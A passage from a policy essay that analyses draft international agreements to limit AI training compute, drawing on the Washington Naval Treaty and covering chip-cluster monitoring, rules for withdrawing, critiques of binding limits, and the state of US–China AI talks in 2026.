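The drafts therefore limit changes to old models more strictly than the training of new ones, so a company gains little by building on an old base. They also set a numerical limit, which avoids arguments over what counts as routine maintenance. This limit is low compared with the European Commission's one-third test, under which another company could use about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on this model before becoming the provider of a new one.

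Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because many models already exceed the 10^24 threshold. They estimate that 50 to 100 such models existed in mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with published weights.

The limit on old models would be much harder to enforce than the limit on new ones. Monitoring covers only clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, they would pass the post-training limit in about 73 days, and the start-up could finish its forbidden run in five months without using any monitored chips. Scher and colleagues say that the cluster limit may have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double these times.

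The freedom to keep using old models also gives developers a reason to finish their largest ones before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

### Battleships listed by name

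In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed on lists naming the existing battleships each country would keep or scrap. The treaty's limits forced them to scrap dozens of large warships.

A list of names leaves little to argue about later, but negotiators may fight over what goes on it. Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the original American proposal would have scrapped. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, though both countries had to scrap older ships.

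The naval treaty also limited changes to the ships each country kept. A country could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but generally could not give it bigger guns. The AI drafts similarly limit the size of changes but don't distinguish between protective and offensive ones. A developer that needed 2 × 10^23 FLOP to make an old model refuse dangerous requests would need the same kind of exemption as the start-up.

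The book's draft requires countries to register their chip clusters within 120 days, but not their models. A developer caught with an unreported 10^25-FLOP model could claim that it was older than the treaty, and inspectors might have no record to check. If countries had registered a digital fingerprint of every large model on the starting date, this lie would be much harder to tell. But models can't be scrapped as reliably as ships like the *Mutsu*, because they can be copied.

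### What staged proposals promise about later stages

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that could lead to their agreement, though they call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement begins in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building it safely.

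This plan contains no promise about how strict the later stages may become. But the same paper includes the full agreement in an appendix, so a government that signs the first declaration can read what the plan's supporters eventually want. For the hypothetical state that didn't know whether it would lose 2 or 12 from the second stage, this is like being told to expect 12. That is honest, but it probably makes governments less willing to sign up to the first stage. The If Anyone Builds It website advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

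For chips, Scher and colleagues do fix the later stages in advance. Governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything above 16 within two years. Owners of small clusters would know when monitoring would reach them, which would help them plan but also give them time to hide their chips.

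*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. The first aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. This minimum period sets how long restrictions should last, but not how strict they may become.

Harack and colleagues compare five kinds of AI agreement by how well states could verify them: sharing knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies and regulating AI. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, but not one to regulate data centres. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort. States would naturally start with what they can already verify, such as a shared research project. If they also promised each other no new obligations, they would rule out limits on training before they had the tools to verify them.

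Under the paper's voting rule, a disagreement leaves the present limit in place. Scher and colleagues mention an option that could reverse this: building chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A disagreement could then shut down a data centre, so either country could tighten the rules by not renewing a licence. That would solve the problem of limits that nobody can lower, but it would also give each government a powerful threat to use in unrelated disputes. Scher and colleagues leave the idea out of their draft and suggest it for countries that are worried about withdrawals.

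### Open-ended duties, capture and withdrawal

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement whose limits other countries can lower later. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would accept it if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They concede that the political will doesn't exist today, and their argument only works for leaders who accept a figure that high. The veto is a better answer for the United States and China. Smaller countries would have to settle for access to AI infrastructure or give in to sanctions.

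A council vote might not bind companies immediately either. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members later made about a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. If the United States joined an AI agreement, Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring companies to obey the council's current limit. Otherwise the council might lower the limit months before any American developer had to follow the new one.

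Countries with their own agenda may also gain control of a body that can tighten rules by majority vote. Countries without large AI developers lose little from a lower limit, and under the book's draft, six of them could be enough to pass one. Some might vote for it to hold back a rival's industry. A cap on each step would reduce this risk while still allowing the limit to fall. For example, the council could need a two-thirds majority to lower the limit more than tenfold in a year. A tenfold cut would be enough to keep up with algorithms that improved sixfold a year, but not with the fastest rates of improvement that MIRI has estimated.

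Scher and colleagues also discuss the fear that governments could use chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers for repression. They answer that superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They may be right, but their argument supports having an agreement, not giving its officials wide discretion.

In both drafts, the right to withdraw offers little of its usual reassurance. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

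The drafts make leaving this hard because a country that kept its chips could act very quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen this to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. They also acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal can fail, as they did when North Korea left the NPT. A country that expects others to tighten the rules, and knows how much it would give up by leaving, will care a great deal about having a veto.

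### The case against signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, argues that the United States should talk to China but avoid binding limits. It warns that Japan left the naval treaty in the 1930s, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. It also warns that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street considers AI even harder to check than warships, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that doesn't.

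The Soviet example is a strong argument against a treaty without inspections, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but a weaker one against an agreement that puts inspectors in every large data centre. Training computation is also a partial equivalent of tonnage, although it becomes less informative as algorithms improve. Still, states can't yet verify rules on data centres, so R Street is right about a treaty signed today.

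Japan left openly, giving notice in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause", which let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. They used it in 1938. If one country doesn't keep its promises, a clause like this protects those that do from falling behind.

An AI agreement could include an escalator clause for training limits, but the clause would defeat the purpose of the MIRI drafts. If superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, a second country would gain nothing by trying to build it too. The drafts therefore try to stop the violator instead of releasing everyone else from the limits. Governments that worry more about military advantage than extinction would probably prefer the escalator clause.

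### US–China talks by December 2026

The United States and China are still far from negotiating anything like these drafts. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

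President Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two conditions that China's state broadcaster had set for the talks: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. The second condition resembles the equal treatment that Japan obtained from the IAEA.

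In late September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue", but the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical. Both describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

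Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

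The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

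The two countries have agreed to set up a communication channel, which belongs to the second of Scher and colleagues' six stages, but have not published the joint declaration that belongs to the first. They have no agreed limit on training, no inspections and no procedure for changing either.

Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce several overlapping arrangements instead of a single treaty. One reason is that the officials who understand advanced models have little authority in either country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates models from the leading companies but cannot stop a release. Neither government has an agency that can both judge technical evidence and commit the country to a decision. This would be a serious problem for a joint council like the one in the MIRI paper, where each country must decide within 30 days whether to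 keep a lower training limit.

The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that the two governments could widen over time. If either government accepted the definition in exchange for a promise not to widen it, later agreements could cover only the dangers included in the original wording.
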